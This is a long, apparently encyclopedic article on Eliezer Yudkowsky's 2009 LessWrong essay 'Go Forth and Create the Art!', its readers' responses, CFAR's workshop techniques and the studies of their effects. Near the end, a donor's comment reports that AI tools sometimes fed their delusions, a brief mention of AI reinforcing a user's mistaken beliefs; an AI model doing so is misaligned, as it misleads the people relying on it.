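# "Go Forth and Create the Art!": Yudkowsky's call to build rationality techniques, and what came of it

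## What the 2009 post asked its readers to do, and why

*Go Forth and Create the Art!* is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, published on 23 April 2009 on LessWrong, a community blog he had founded the month before. He had spent two years writing almost daily about how people reason and how they could reason better. In the essay, he told his readers that he had covered only part of the subject, would probably not write the rest, and was leaving it to them.

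The earlier essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson from November 2006. He used them as LessWrong's initial content when it opened. Readers call them the Sequences because he arranged them in series to be read in order. A book edition, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, followed in 2015. Their subject is what Yudkowsky called the art of rationality, a set of skills that a person can learn and practise like a martial art. It consists of epistemic rationality, which is skill at forming true beliefs, and instrumental rationality, which is skill at achieving one's goals, whatever they are.

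The last series, *The Craft and the Community*, ran through March and April 2009 and dealt with how a group might develop and teach the art. In one of its essays, Yudkowsky complained that self-described rationalists train less systematically than a first-dan black belt trains in hitting people. "Go Forth" closes the series in the site's index, though he posted two more pieces within the week. In one of them, "Less Meta", he complained that the series had steered readers toward conversation about conversation and made what they had already achieved look small beside grander dreams. In the book edition, "Go Forth" does come last, and the summaries in *Rationality Reading Group* list it as number 333, the final numbered essay.

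### The missing parts

Yudkowsky began by saying that he thought he had supplied ways to untangle confused questions and to tell real reasoning from fake. He had worked these out for his own projects and warned that they might not suit everyone. To people who asked what good any of it was, he offered the example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. He thought that knowing how to spot this mistake in an argument was hardly esoteric.

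Then he listed the gaps. The two he felt most keenly were akrasia (failing to do what one judges best, as in procrastination) and getting groups to work together. He had written about both in the preceding weeks without solving either. Tricks against procrastination seemed to him as unpredictable as the Shangri-La diet, which works amazingly well for some people and fails completely for others, himself included, for no known reason. He had also observed that the programmers, atheists and science fiction fans who made up much of his audience are stunningly bad at joint projects, partly because they voice every disagreement but keep their agreement to themselves.

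He also admitted that he had concentrated on epistemic rationality at the expense of instrumental rationality. The art still lacked training, teaching, and verification, meaning a way to test whether a technique or a school makes people more rational, which several essays in the series discussed. It also lacked an experimental science built on the results of such tests. A generous list of what was missing would add better introductory texts, better slogans, alliances with related causes, and some remedy for the shortage of women.

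That is most of what a newcomer would expect an art of rationality to contain. Yudkowsky mainly had methods for noticing bad thinking, and his main argument in the post is that these are the right methods to have first.

### The saving throw

Yudkowsky argued that people who have never studied reasoning have so little to build on that they don't suspect there is anything to find. Some do come to suspect it and start thinking about thinking, but he thought that by default they immediately go wrong, producing a theory that feels deep but explains nothing, and then stick with it. His examples were Freudian psychoanalysis and Hegel, whom he cited through an essay by the Australian philosopher David Stove. He added that such people might also invent a new religion. He had met the same temptations in artificial intelligence, where people trying to build a mind are drawn to mysterious words and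 to the one amazing idea that solves everything.

Yudkowsky calls an explanation fake if it sounds like an account of something but would have fitted the opposite outcome equally well. In *Fake Explanations*, a physics instructor shows students a metal plate beside a hot radiator. The side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. The students propose air currents, or strange metals in the plate, but the instructor had turned the plate around before they came in. None of them said that the temperatures seemed impossible, which would have been the useful thing to notice.

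An affective death spiral is a feedback loop between liking an idea and believing good things about it. Suppose someone invents a theory of motivation that seems to explain their own laziness. They like the theory, so when it also seems to explain a friend's divorce, they don't check carefully, and the apparent success makes them like it more. A year later they are using it to explain events far outside its original subject, such as the fall of Rome.

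Yudkowsky hoped that someone who had learned to recognise these two failures could ask how people ought to think about a new problem without immediately running away or making things up. They might read the experimental psychology, and they would have some idea of what separates a real explanation from a fake one. He called this a "saving throw", a role-playing game term for a dice roll that gives a character a chance to escape a trap. So the seemingly narrow skill of catching fakes may be part of what a beginner needs before they can build the rest. He called his starting premise, that such a barrier exists, a guess.

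### Does spotting bad theories help anyone invent good methods?

Yudkowsky supported his premise that people go wrong by default with a few famous cases, but he did not count the people who tried and did well. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman are awkward counterexamples. They studied thinking for a living and discovered the conjunction fallacy, which Yudkowsky himself used as an example of a useful piece of the art. They did not go astray, even though they had no Sequences to read. Their habit of running experiments seems to have kept them on course. If that habit is enough, then training in fake-detection is only one of the ways to get over the barrier.

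Michael Vassar, commenting under the post, disputed the premise on different grounds. He agreed that people who try to improve on rationality usually go badly wrong, but denied that this is the first thing they do. His example was Seth Roberts, the psychologist who devised the Shangri-La diet. Vassar thought that Roberts did eventually go wrong, but that his criticisms of existing scientific practice and his proposals for improving it remained valid. If that pattern is common, beginners with no safeguard against going wrong can still contribute something before they do.

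Vassar also called Hegel a grossly unfair example, since very many philosophers consider him a fraud. A reader who didn't much care for Hegel either replied that he is still popular and influential, and that Marx took his ideas about alienation from him, so he is a fair example of what people mean by a great philosopher. Someone else objected that popularity is irrelevant to whether a thinker was right. The reply was that nobody had said otherwise, and that the dispute was over whether Hegel is typical. This dispute matters less to the argument than the point about Roberts, because Yudkowsky could have replaced Hegel with another philosopher and kept his claim.

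Stove's essay supports the post less directly than the post suggests. In *What is Wrong with Our Thoughts?*, Stove (1991) called the great thinkers proper objects of pity, "but even more, of horror". But his main point was that nobody knows what is wrong with them. He quoted Plotinus, Hegel and Foucault and claimed that each had gone wrong in a different way. He then wrote out forty statements about the number three, nearly all of them mad, and said he could name the fault in only two, one of which was plainly false and the other self-contradictory. He thought that understanding one philosopher's errors would probably not help anyone understand the next philosopher's.

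That counts against a general skill of fake-detection, but less than it seems to, because Stove conceded that he could not prove that even two of his specimens differed in kind. In a short post about the essay, *What Is Wrong With Our Thoughts*, Yudkowsky rejected the idea of cataloguing errors because, he said, there are exponentially more possible crazy thoughts than sane ones. One of his readers instead tried to cover the whole list with four headings: false, self-contradictory, unconnected to anything one could observe, and useless even if true. If something like that works, a learner needs a few general questions rather than a catalogue of errors. Another reader thought that much of the supposed gibberish was only jargon, and that a paper on quantum physics looks just as meaningless to an outsider.

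Bishop Berkeley is a harder case for Yudkowsky's claim. Stove thought him unusually good at finding other philosophers' mistakes, especially Locke's, yet Berkeley concluded that physical things cannot exist outside a mind. He had all or much of the skill that Yudkowsky wanted beginners to have, and it did not prevent this error. A saving throw gives only a chance of avoiding error, so one philosopher's failure does not refute the claim. But Berkeley is the closest to a test case in either essay, and his example is evidence against it.

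Being able to judge a theory is also different from knowing whether a technique works. In the comments, a reader asked what separates the art from pseudoscience if nobody has shown that it produces results. One answer was that people judge the sanity of an idea long before the results are in, as when a physicist dismisses a crackpot's paper without checking his experiments. The reply was that the physicist can do this because she already has experimental results of her own to judge by. That reply seems right, and it applies most strongly to akrasia, where there were few such results in 2009. The Shangri-La diet had a metabolic rationale, but Yudkowsky had to try the diet to learn that it would fail for him, however closely he examined the rationale. Skill at catching fakes can shorten a list of candidate techniques, but it doesn't produce new ones or show which of the remaining ones work.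 Yudkowsky partly conceded this by naming verification among the things still to be built.

### Leave the house

The post ends with two pieces of advice. The first is to draw on many sources. Yudkowsky had taken his own material from many authors, experiments and fields, and he warned readers against getting all their rationality from one person. He called drawing strength from a single founder "strictly an idiom of cults" and said he knew of no true science that did so.

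The second is to develop the art while trying to do something else, preferably something hard enough to break one's old understanding. He doubted that anyone would get far by sitting down and wondering how to fight akrasia.

He had tried to make that point two weeks earlier, in *Mandatory Secret Identities*, and readers had thrown it out. The worry there was about martial arts schools, where a devoted student comes to dream of opening a school of their own, so that the art ends up producing teachers of the art. His remedy was a rule about respect:

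respect due to an instructor = min(respect for them as a rationality instructor, respect for what they have done apart from that)

The "min" means the lower of the two figures counts, so an instructor whom students rate nine out of ten in the classroom and four for everything else gets a four. The outside life, which he called a secret identity, did not have to be especially impressive. The instructor could be a mathematician at a small university who had a few original proofs, or a programmer who had been through three failed startups.

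One reader objected with a hypothetical choice between two teachers. John is a world-famous physicist who also teaches rationality. Mary has only ever taught rationality, but her students do better than John's in their careers and in every contest between the two schools. The reader suggested that it would be irrational to study with John. Yudkowsky replied that the rule could be dropped if anyone ever had outside measures that good, though he still suspected that the Johns would turn out to be the better teachers. Another reader brought up Nadia Boulanger, whom composers such as Aaron Copland revered as a teacher, though she was an unremarkable musician compared with her pupils. Someone conceded in reply that the rule might need a clause for teachers with great students.

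The most useful comment came from a reader who liked the conclusion but thought the argument for it was defective. The reader argued that teachers should be judged by how their students turn out, and that people use a teacher's own achievements as a substitute when no such record exists. Nobody had yet run a rationality school long enough to have one, so the rule was a stopgap for missing verification. According to a later comment under the post, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the nonprofit that later taught such techniques, never made the rule a formal requirement. The book omits the essay.

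Yudkowsky had already given a deeper version of the same advice in *Something to Protect*, from January 2008. There he contrasted Western superheroes, who get their powers and then look for something to do with them, with heroes in Japanese fiction, whose power comes from having someone to protect. He thought rationalists come about the way the Japanese heroes do. If a person devoted to "rationality" has a mistaken idea of what it is, devotion only entrenches the mistake, and it takes a stake in something else to make them correct it.

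He illustrated this with a choice between saving 400 people for certain and saving 500 with a probability of 90 per cent, with nobody saved otherwise. Many people feel that the certain option is the rational one. But if a parent knows only that their daughter is one of the 500, her chance of being saved is 80 per cent under the first option (400 in 500) and 90 per cent under the second. A parent who cares more about her than about looking rational will do this calculation, and may discover that their idea of rationality was wrong.

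Zack Davis later tightened the argument in *Something To Protect*, pointing out that someone whose only goal is to count as rational can always claim afterwards to have intended whatever happened, whereas a goal outside rationality fixes in advance what would count as winning.

This is the better half of the case for leaving the house, but it doesn't tell people without a cause what to do. One reader wrote that nothing was desperately important to him and that Yudkowsky had forbidden him simply to pick a cause, and asked whether he was therefore doomed. Yudkowsky called it a good question but said he could not answer from experience, since his own cause "just fell into my lap". The essay also remarks in brackets that the trouble with becoming a master rationalist is that one needs quite a bit of rationality to start, which anticipates the barrier argument of the following year.

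By April 2009 he was less sure of all this. He wrote that he might be too idealistic, or might be generalising from his own history, and that the next part of the art might come from people who studied rationality directly, with no other purpose. He was content to wait and see where the new pieces came from. He closed by asking readers to go out, attempt difficult things, and "radio back" what they learned. They could do this without leaving the site, since it was online, and he hoped that its voting system would stop the decay that had ended every community he had tried to build before.

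### The first readers

Several people thought the post read like a farewell, or like the old master's speech in a fantasy novel. Yudkowsky said he was cutting back on writing but not stopping.

Others doubted that Yudkowsky had the right audience. One commenter wrote, "We're mostly computer programmers who are looking for something else to read," and added that they did this when they ought to be working. Yudkowsky answered that not everyone could be his target for everything he taught, and that those who felt unequal to the task could give some of their time to people who were up to it. Then he told them to start training. Another reader wondered how much of the existing material any one person on the site knew well enough to use regularly, and worried that people would build on things they hadn't mastered. Nobody in the thread had figures, but the question is fair, since Yudkowsky's argument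 treats the Sequences as a base.

The sharpest worry was that LessWrong would become "rationalist-porn for daydreamers". One commenter replied that it largely already was and always would be, but that a site that was 95 per cent entertainment and 5 per cent effective would still be worth having. Another reader was more optimistic, citing the site's many clever people and unusual politeness. Someone proposed that every article should recommend an action, but the proposal failed when people tried to define what would count as one.

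Julian, the reader who had raised the worry, proposed a remedy in a separate post, *Fix it and tell us what you did*. It asked readers to find an irrational habit that was holding them back, decide privately to fix it, set a short deadline, and report at the deadline whether or not it had worked. One commenter wanted people to define success before they started, since otherwise they would persuade themselves that they had changed. Under the original post, someone had already suggested announcing each attempt in advance, as medical researchers do when they register trials, so that failures would not go unreported.

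One doubter asked whether this was a new art or repackaged self-help, and feared that the project would end up as amateur behavioural psychology. A contributor to *Wired*, who saw nothing wrong with amateurs, said his editors would take a story about real tools for becoming more rational, but not one about people confirming their identity as rationalists.

When Julian's post had 26 upvotes, another reader commented that it would be interesting to see whether anyone did what it proposed. He thought there was about a 50% chance that Julian himself was working to a deadline. The proposal felt to him like something people passionately approve of in public but leave for others to do.

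## The techniques that were built, and how they were taught

The largest attempt to supply the missing training came from Yudkowsky's own colleagues. He worked at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence. The institute wanted to spin off a separate group to teach rationality. In January 2012 he advertised for people to write exercises, some of which he was already drafting with Anna Salamon, a few hourly staff and some volunteers. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) dates from the same year, and its EA Forum wiki entry names Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as its founders.

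The evidence that Yudkowsky influenced CFAR is strong. Salamon wrote in CFAR's December 2025 fundraising post that she first took up the work at his suggestion, and that the classic classes descend from the Sequences. A commenter in the question-and-answer thread *We run the Center for Applied Rationality AMA happening now* believed that all the founding staff had read the Sequences.

The evidence that the post led to CFAR is much weaker. LessWrong's list of pages that link to *Go Forth and Create the Art!* includes a 2011 case study of the New York readers' group but no founding document of CFAR. The post and CFAR probably just share an origin. Yudkowsky complained throughout the spring of 2009 that nobody trained people in rationality, and he left the job to his readers. Three years later he was helping to train people himself.

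Salamon has recalled that the original hope was to make millions of people, or at least hundreds of thousands, more rational through clubs and schools. Yudkowsky tried to write a lesson on sunk costs (money or effort already spent, which people wrongly treat as a reason to carry on) that someone with little grasp of the subject could teach by reading it aloud to a group. By the time of the first short camps in 2012, the plan had mostly shrunk to teaching people who were unusually easy to teach and would pay. Salamon preferred this partly because CFAR would then answer to its students rather than to a donor with an agenda.

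In December 2013 CFAR was still asking donors to help it create free and cheap courses "with far broader reach", and it had helped develop an undergraduate course at Berkeley with the physicist Saul Perlmutter. Later it narrowed its audience again, to AI researchers, people in the effective altruism movement (which tries to do the most good with limited resources), and "rationality geeks" willing to work on hard problems such as AI safety.

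### How CFAR made a class

In a 2012 advertisement, Yudkowsky compared reading about rationality to learning baseball from essays on technique. He wanted people to practice the skills. To build a unit, someone had to pick a skill, work out what thinking it requires, and invent exercises that make people do that thinking. They then wrote many examples, which turned out to be a bottleneck, and assembled a session of about 90 minutes. They would try it on newcomers, revise it heavily, and try it again.

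One reader objected that Yudkowsky had once thought a way of testing rationality should come before exercises. An organiser replied that measures would help but that there was no benefit in waiting for them. The reader was unconvinced, arguing that a guru could teach people to notice "post-colonial alienation" everywhere, and they would get better at noticing it. Someone else pointed out that there is a definite answer to whether a decision involves a sunk cost, so a teacher can at least test whether students have learned to spot one. Such a test wouldn't show whether spotting sunk costs improves anyone's life. The argument seems a fair defence of the sunk-cost unit, but it applies to few of the classes that CFAR went on to teach.

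Duncan Sabien (2018), in *Center for Applied Rationality Workshop (2018)*, a transcribed talk he gave as CFAR's curriculum director, explained where the material came from. Staff sometimes used findings from cognitive science, but the research often didn't address what they cared about. So they looked at moments when their own behaviour went wrong, and compared the second-by-second thinking of very effective and very ineffective people. He said roughly a third of the techniques began with a staff member who happened not to make a common mistake and could no longer stand watching everyone else make it.

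CFAR's staff tried draft classes on volunteers, taught them at workshops, and revised them after watching the participants and reading their surveys. The survey ratings seem to have measured appeal as well as usefulness. When CFAR taught one technique under its academic name, "implementation intentions", participants rated it three out of ten and wouldn't learn it. CFAR renamed it "TAPs" and, Sabien said, everybody loved it.

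From 2012 to 2020 CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or more, for about 1,900 guests in all. The standard fee was $3,900 throughout, and guests who later decided the retreat hadn't been worth it could ask for a refund. Full-time staff did most of the teaching. Most donations came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way.

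### Trigger-action plans

Sabien also wrote CFAR's handbook, which is free online. Its chapter *Trigger-Action Planning* begins with habits people already have, such as pulling out a phone when it buzzes. A trigger-action plan, or TAP, is a deliberate habit of the same kind. The learner chooses a goal, finds a trigger that will occur anyway, decides on an action to follow it, and mentally rehearses doing the action after the trigger. Sabien recommends ten complete rehearsals with the eyes closed.

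Suppose someone wants more exercise but always takes the lift at work. "When I go inside" is a vague trigger, so they use the feel of the metal door handle against their palm. When they feel it, they look over at the stairs.

CFAR taught people only to look at the stairs, because telling them to take the stairs had gone wrong in early classes. When the staff followed up, they found that many participants had in effect trained themselves to touch the door handle, take the lift and feel guilty. Looking takes almost no effort and gives the person a chance to decide. Sabien similarly got himself to think about using his elliptical machine by touching it every morning on his way out of the bedroom.

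The learner keeps a written list of TAPs and checks it at the end of the week. If they have looked at the stairs every day for two weeks and never climbed them, forgetting was not the problem, and they need a different technique. The method also works on thoughts. Someone who wants to be a better friend might use being reminded of a friend as the cue to write down a gift idea.

TAPs have the strongest research support of the four techniques. They come from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's work on implementation intentions, which psychologists have studied for almost thirty years (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, *If-then planning*). Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis, which Sabien cites, pooled 94 studies with 8,461 participants. People who formed if-then plans did better than controls by an average of 0.65 standard deviations, and by 0.59 in the 34 studies of personal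 or health goals. The plans help less when people are not very committed to the goal. However, the switch from climbing the stairs to looking at them rests on CFAR's own follow-up, and the published averages may not apply to this gentler version.

### The inner simulator

"Inner simulator" is CFAR's name for a person's intuitive sense of how things usually go, such as the expectation that a laptop balanced on the edge of a table will end up on the floor. People often make plans without consulting it. In an experiment Sabien describes in *Murphyjitsu*, 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as it could. Their average estimate was 48.6 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5 days.

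Murphyjitsu, named after Murphy's law, is a way of testing a plan with the inner simulator. For example, someone who means to go running three mornings a week writes down concrete steps, such as buying shoes on Saturday and setting an alarm for half past six. Then they imagine hearing from their future self that three months have passed and they have hardly run at all. If this would shock them, the plan passes. If it wouldn't surprise them, they ask what happened, and perhaps they think at once of the first wet morning. They add a remedy for rain and imagine the failure again, repeating this until failure would surprise them.

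Research gives some support to the step of imagining that the failure has already happened. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people who pictured an outcome as having already occurred thought of a greater number of plausible routes to it than people who only considered that it might occur. The decision researcher Gary Klein built the "premortem" on the same idea, asking a team to assume that its project has failed and explain why. But thinking of more ways to fail doesn't necessarily make people fail less often, and Sabien says that no formal research has tested Murphyjitsu as a whole.

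The weak point is the stopping rule, because it relies on intuition, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. A driver on ice for the first time slams on the brakes because they expect braking to stop the car. Similarly, someone planning something they have never done may be sincerely shocked at the idea of failing, and stop checking when they most need to continue.

### Goal factoring

Sabien introduces *Goal Factoring* with a tired person choosing between a friend's party and an evening at home with leftovers and a film. Goal factoring has the person ask what they want from each option and whether a third plan would provide all of it, whereas most people weigh the two options against each other. If the person wants to see one particular friend at the party but also wants to rest, they could invite that friend over for the film.

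*Goal Factoring*, from a day-by-day online course, sets out the procedure. The learner picks an action, which can be something they already do, and lists the goals behind it and everything they dislike about it. They break these down until the parts seem irreducible. Then they look for actions that would serve the goals better with fewer drawbacks, and imagine the new plan to see whether they would go through with it. In an example from LessWrong's *Goal Factoring*, someone who goes to the gym for exercise and browses Facebook for company replaces both by playing tennis with a friend.

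People tend to leave embarrassing goals off the list, such as wanting to be seen at the gym. One version of the class tests for this by having the learner imagine a button that would achieve every goal on the list and eliminate the action. If they hesitate to press it, something is missing from the list.

Goal factoring has no source in psychology. Sabien calls it a plain application of reductionism, the practice of understanding a thing through its parts. It came partly from Geoff Anders, who ran Leverage Research, a group separate from CFAR. Since at least 2011, Anders had been teaching people to draw their goals as a diagram, with arrows from each activity to what it achieves. He attended the third workshop as a participant and taught the first class called "Goal Factoring" at the fourth, in November 2012.

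### Double crux

Unlike the other three techniques, which are for one person, double crux is for two people who disagree. Sabien's *Double Crux* gives the example of Alice, who thinks that society should put more resources into space exploration, and Bob, who thinks that would be a decadent waste. If they keep repeating their conclusions, neither learns anything.

Two people who disagree each look for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. A double crux is a statement they disagree about that is a crux for both. For example, Alice might support space exploration because she thinks a settlement on Mars could survive a catastrophe on Earth, and would change her mind if it couldn't. Bob might oppose it, but would change his mind if the settlement could survive. They can then set aside their other arguments and find out whether a settlement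 could manage without supplies from Earth.

It works best when both people know the method and have agreed to use it, though one person can try it alone. It also requires each person to have a belief that would change their mind if they gave it up. If Alice has ten modest reasons for her view, losing any one of them may not change her mind.

CFAR developed double crux by asking why some arguments go so much better than others. When it published the method, CFAR said the core idea was fairly settled but the execution was still changing, with Galef, Critch, Salamon and several others trying variations. The staff had also reworked much of the rest of the curriculum because of double crux.

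### Practice outside the classes

By 2018 Sabien was telling audiences that the techniques were "all sort of fake". He meant that rationality doesn't really divide into separate moves like kicks and punches, and that instructors invent the divisions so that people can practise. Most staff and alumni rarely sat down to do goal factoring, and people who set out to collect every technique tended to stop improving early.

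The four techniques lean towards the practical side of the gaps Yudkowsky listed in 2009. TAPs and Murphyjitsu deal with parts of akrasia. Double crux helps two people work through a disagreement, but doesn't go as far as helping a group finish a project. In *CFAR*, a blog post about his time as a participant, Hoffman wrote that the classes were far better honed than in 2011, but he was disappointed that much of the material on forming true beliefs had been "neglected, postponed, or abandoned".

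Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, started from the problem of how to tell whether practice is working. In an August 2023 essay, he called his approach "feedbackloop-first rationality", which means finding an activity that quickly shows people whether they were right and using it to train their thinking. One of his later exercises uses *Baba is You*, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules by pushing words around. The learner studies a level before making any moves, writes a plan, estimates how likely the plan's assumptions are to be true, and then tries it.

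*Optimistic assumptions longterm planning and cope* describes three fairly young AI alignment researchers trying this exercise, one at a time. Each decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption held, then talked themselves into thinking the assumption was about 70 per cent likely to be true. All three plans failed because those assumptions were false. A test of three people on a video game can't show how often researchers do this in their work. But learners find out within an hour whether their plan works, whereas someone using Murphyjitsu on a career plan might wait a year.

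Logan Strohl's "naturalism" is slower and more private. Sabien's handbook recommends it as a way of building awareness, something like "TAPs for Noticing". Learners practise noticing a particular experience as it happens, before trying to change anything. Progress means noticing more, so learners judge their own progress.

Some people practise in local groups. One in Berlin produced a handout for a "Rationality Dojo" in 2022, while CFAR was mostly dormant, and a LessWrong post in November 2025 set out principles for running a dojo. Both link to chapters of CFAR's handbook.

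### CFAR's return

CFAR (2025) says it was active from 2012 to 2020 and then quiet until mid-2025. It returned with two trial workshops, on 5–9 November 2025 in California and 21–25 January 2026 near Austin, Texas. It also asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", because it no longer wanted to look like the one official centre. Sabien, who had left in 2019, publicly warned people not to attend.

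The format was the same as before, with about 25 participants in a house for four and a half days. The fee now ranged from $2,000, for people under 25 or earning less than $75,000 a year, to $5,000, for people earning more than $170,000. After inflation, even the top rate was lower than the 2012 fee of $3,900, which is worth roughly $5,500 today.

About two thirds of the content was classic, including TAPs and the inner simulator. The new third was meant to get people to pay more attention to how their minds already work, instead of imposing techniques on themselves like a distant planner. For instance, they might keep a "surprise log" of moments when their reactions surprised them. The first two days were full of classes, and the rest was for fitting the skills into ordinary life. In an activity called Questing, people took turns working on anything they liked for about ten minutes while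 a partner assisted. Questing scored highest of any activity on the November survey.

All the instructors now work very part-time. Salamon thinks developing rationality classes is healthy only when mixed with other work. She says Yudkowsky said so first, but she didn't believe him. This is close to the "secret identity" rule that LessWrong readers rejected in 2009. Another problem, which she hasn't solved, is that CFAR's guests try new ways of thinking in a comfortable house, with much less to test them against than people have at the Burning Man festival. People there experiment with who they are but also have to repair complicated electronics in the desert, so they soon find out whether their new state of mind helps them do it.

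*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* describes the Austin workshop, which its author flew from Australia to attend. Classes had six to ten students and one instructor, and their quality varied a lot. In the ones the author enjoyed most, the instructor gave practical examples for about 20 minutes and the students then practised in pairs for about 40. The author already knew the theory of double crux but found it much more useful to try it with a trusted partner. The author had trouble following some of the more theoretical classes.

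The clearest gain came during Questing, when talking to instructors about current research problems saved the author at least 20 hours of work. The author admitted that this was closer to professional advice than to rationality training and was probably available elsewhere, but doubted they would have raised the problems in another setting. They also guessed that a small local group working through the handbook might get 20 per cent of the benefit.

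CFAR then announced a third workshop, for 30 September to 4 October 2026 in the San Francisco Bay Area, with the same mix of old and new classes.

In a comment on CFAR's December fundraising post, one donor said that its account of its plans had left out something important. The donor argued that from 2026 onward the art would no longer consist of human techniques alone, but of people using AI tools and agents to make better decisions. They had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build adjustable timelines for working backwards from a goal, and found that these gave them an intuitive feel for the constraints. They also thought that AI was very good at rough numerical estimates and might mediate disagreements using something like double crux. AI had sometimes helped them to think and sometimes fed their delusions, and they suspected that telling these apart would be part of the skill. They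 suggested that a different centre might take on this work.

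## Whether the training works: the tests and their results

Five weeks before "Go Forth", Yudkowsky asked LessWrong readers how anyone could tell whether training had made a person more rational. In *Three Levels of Rationality Verification*, he argued that what a group can do with its ideas depends overwhelmingly on how well it can check them. He sorted possible checks into three levels.

A reputational test is a realistic trial that a teacher or school can't pass with just charisma and good stories. A martial arts master passes one by fighting the masters of other schools and not losing too often. A rationality school might run a hedge fund. If the fund did well, people would have some reason to respect the school, but they wouldn't know which of its teachings had helped.

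An experimental test can show which of two teaching methods works better. Researchers randomly assign students to method A or method B, measure everyone the same way and compare the averages. The measure can be fairly crude, because errors in individual scores tend to cancel out over a hundred people. Yudkowsky's example was asking people how good they feel on a scale of 1 to 10, which had proved useful for studying happiness.

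An organisational test has to accurately assess an individual who badly wants to pass. If a hedge fund decided to hire only happy people, applicants would all rate their happiness a ten. Yudkowsky thought people also learn to game school exams, university degrees and investment returns. He had no good rationality test at any level, and begged his readers for ideas, including stupid ones.

Yudkowsky had already warned them what happens without tests. Gillian Russell, a philosopher and martial artist, recalls that when she was eleven, her teacher said she could kill a bull with one blow if she punched the air devotedly for three years, and she believed it. She uses "epistemic viciousness" to mean having vices, such as gullibility, that make a person bad at forming true beliefs. In *Epistemic Viciousness*, Yudkowsky summarised her account of why martial arts encourage it. Students treat the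 training hall as sacred and defer to long-dead masters. They can't learn the art from a book, so they have to trust the teacher, and someone who has practised a move for twenty years doesn't want to hear that it fails. They also have little evidence about what works, which Russell calls data poverty, because they can't break necks to check their technique. She criticised martial artists for believing what they are told as if they had plenty of data, not for lacking it. Yudkowsky thought all these risks would apply to a "rationality dojo".

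One of his readers pointed out that mixed martial arts tournaments had since produced a lot of data by matching fighters of different styles against each other. Others replied that a ring has a referee and only one opponent, so the winner's style may not be the best one for surviving a street attack. People would argue similarly about what a hedge fund or any other contest for rationalists leaves out.

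Psychotherapy was the other warning in *The Craft and the Community*. Yudkowsky thought that therapists had won prestige by founding new schools and attracting followers, because nobody could show that one school got better results than another. He was relying on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, whose evidence is more favourable to therapists than this suggests. *Dawes on Therapy* relates that Dawes described a 1977 review of 375 studies that found psychotherapy very effective. But according to Dawes (1994), in *House of cards*, the same review found that results were unrelated to the therapist's credentials or experience, or to the type of therapy. Apparently therapy did help people, but not for the reasons the rival schools gave. (Yudkowsky later noted that he had heard of evidence favouring cognitive behavioural therapy.) A CFAR workshop might likewise help people because they spend four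 days thinking about their problems in encouraging company, whatever techniques it teaches them.

### The 2012 trial

CFAR tested its first short camps, in the summer of 2012, by admitting 15 applicants at random and using 17 others as controls. Both groups answered surveys beforehand and about a year later, and so did some of their friends. CFAR also interviewed people about intellectual topics and scored their answers for epistemic rationality, but the scoring proved too unreliable to continue.

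In December 2013, CFAR reported that income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen. Emotional stability, which the survey assessed with two statements about handling stress and getting nervous, had improved significantly (p = .002). So had general self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can solve the problems they meet (p = .007). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the camp had no effect. But CFAR had asked a great many questions, most of which showed no clear effect, and testing that many outcomes is likely to produce a few low p-values by chance.

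The trial was also far too small. With groups of 15 and 17, an effect would have to be about one standard deviation, which is enormous for happiness, for a simple comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The results make it unlikely that the camps transformed people's lives within a year, but they can't rule out moderate benefits. CFAR said the question was still unsettled. It told a reader that it had expected mostly negative results and wanted to learn which hypotheses to test properly later. It hoped to run a second randomised trial when it had the money. Two years later it still hadn't published the full results of the first trial, and its researcher admitted that not doing so was a mistake.

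### The 2015 study

CFAR's next study was much larger but had no control group. Dan Keys explained in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that a randomised trial would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year. Instead, CFAR surveyed 196 people about a week before their workshops, which ran from February 2014 to April 2015. About a year later, 135 of them answered again. Their average age was 27.

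The table gives the change in each measure as an effect size (d), in standard deviations. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Area | Significant improvement | No significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Satisfaction with work 0.36; feeling less stuck 0.31; happiness 0.19; life satisfaction 0.17; satisfaction with romantic life 0.15 | Satisfaction with social life 0.11; social support 0.11 |
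| Personality | Conscientiousness 0.24; general self-efficacy 0.16; emotional stability 0.13; extraversion 0.12 | Agreeableness 0.09; growth mindset (believing one can change) 0.07; openness 0.01; perfectionism −0.07 |
| Behaviour | Finding emotions helpful 0.41; rate of acquiring useful techniques 0.34 | Disjunctive reasoning 0.19; useful conversations 0.02 |
| Productivity | Effective approaches to projects 0.45; motivation while working 0.24 | Self-rated efficiency 0.21; income 0.05; hours worked −0.10 |

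Thirteen of the 24 measures improved significantly. If nothing had changed, chance would have produced about one significant result, so people did answer differently a year later. Most of the differences were modest. The gain in work satisfaction, one of the largest, would move an average participant from the 50th to the 64th percentile of the group's pre-workshop scores. The improvements in emotional stability and self-efficacy match the results of the 2012 trial.

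Some gains have a mundane explanation. Satisfaction with romantic life rose mainly because more people were in relationships, 67 per cent, up from 58 per cent. Those with partners were no more satisfied than partnered people had been the year before. The workshop may have helped some participants find a partner, but people in their twenties often find one without a workshop.

The study provides very little evidence about whether participants reasoned better. Keys wrote that participants' epistemics were not a focus, although the survey included four tests of reasoning. To prevent people from doing better just from having seen a question before, CFAR gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so it was comparing two small groups of different people. On three of the tests (calibration, anchoring and framing), participants as a whole didn't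 show a statistically significant bias to begin with, so there was no measurable error for the workshop to reduce. CFAR had run into a similar problem when it gave standard rationality questionnaires to people at a LessWrong meetup, who scored close to the maximum.

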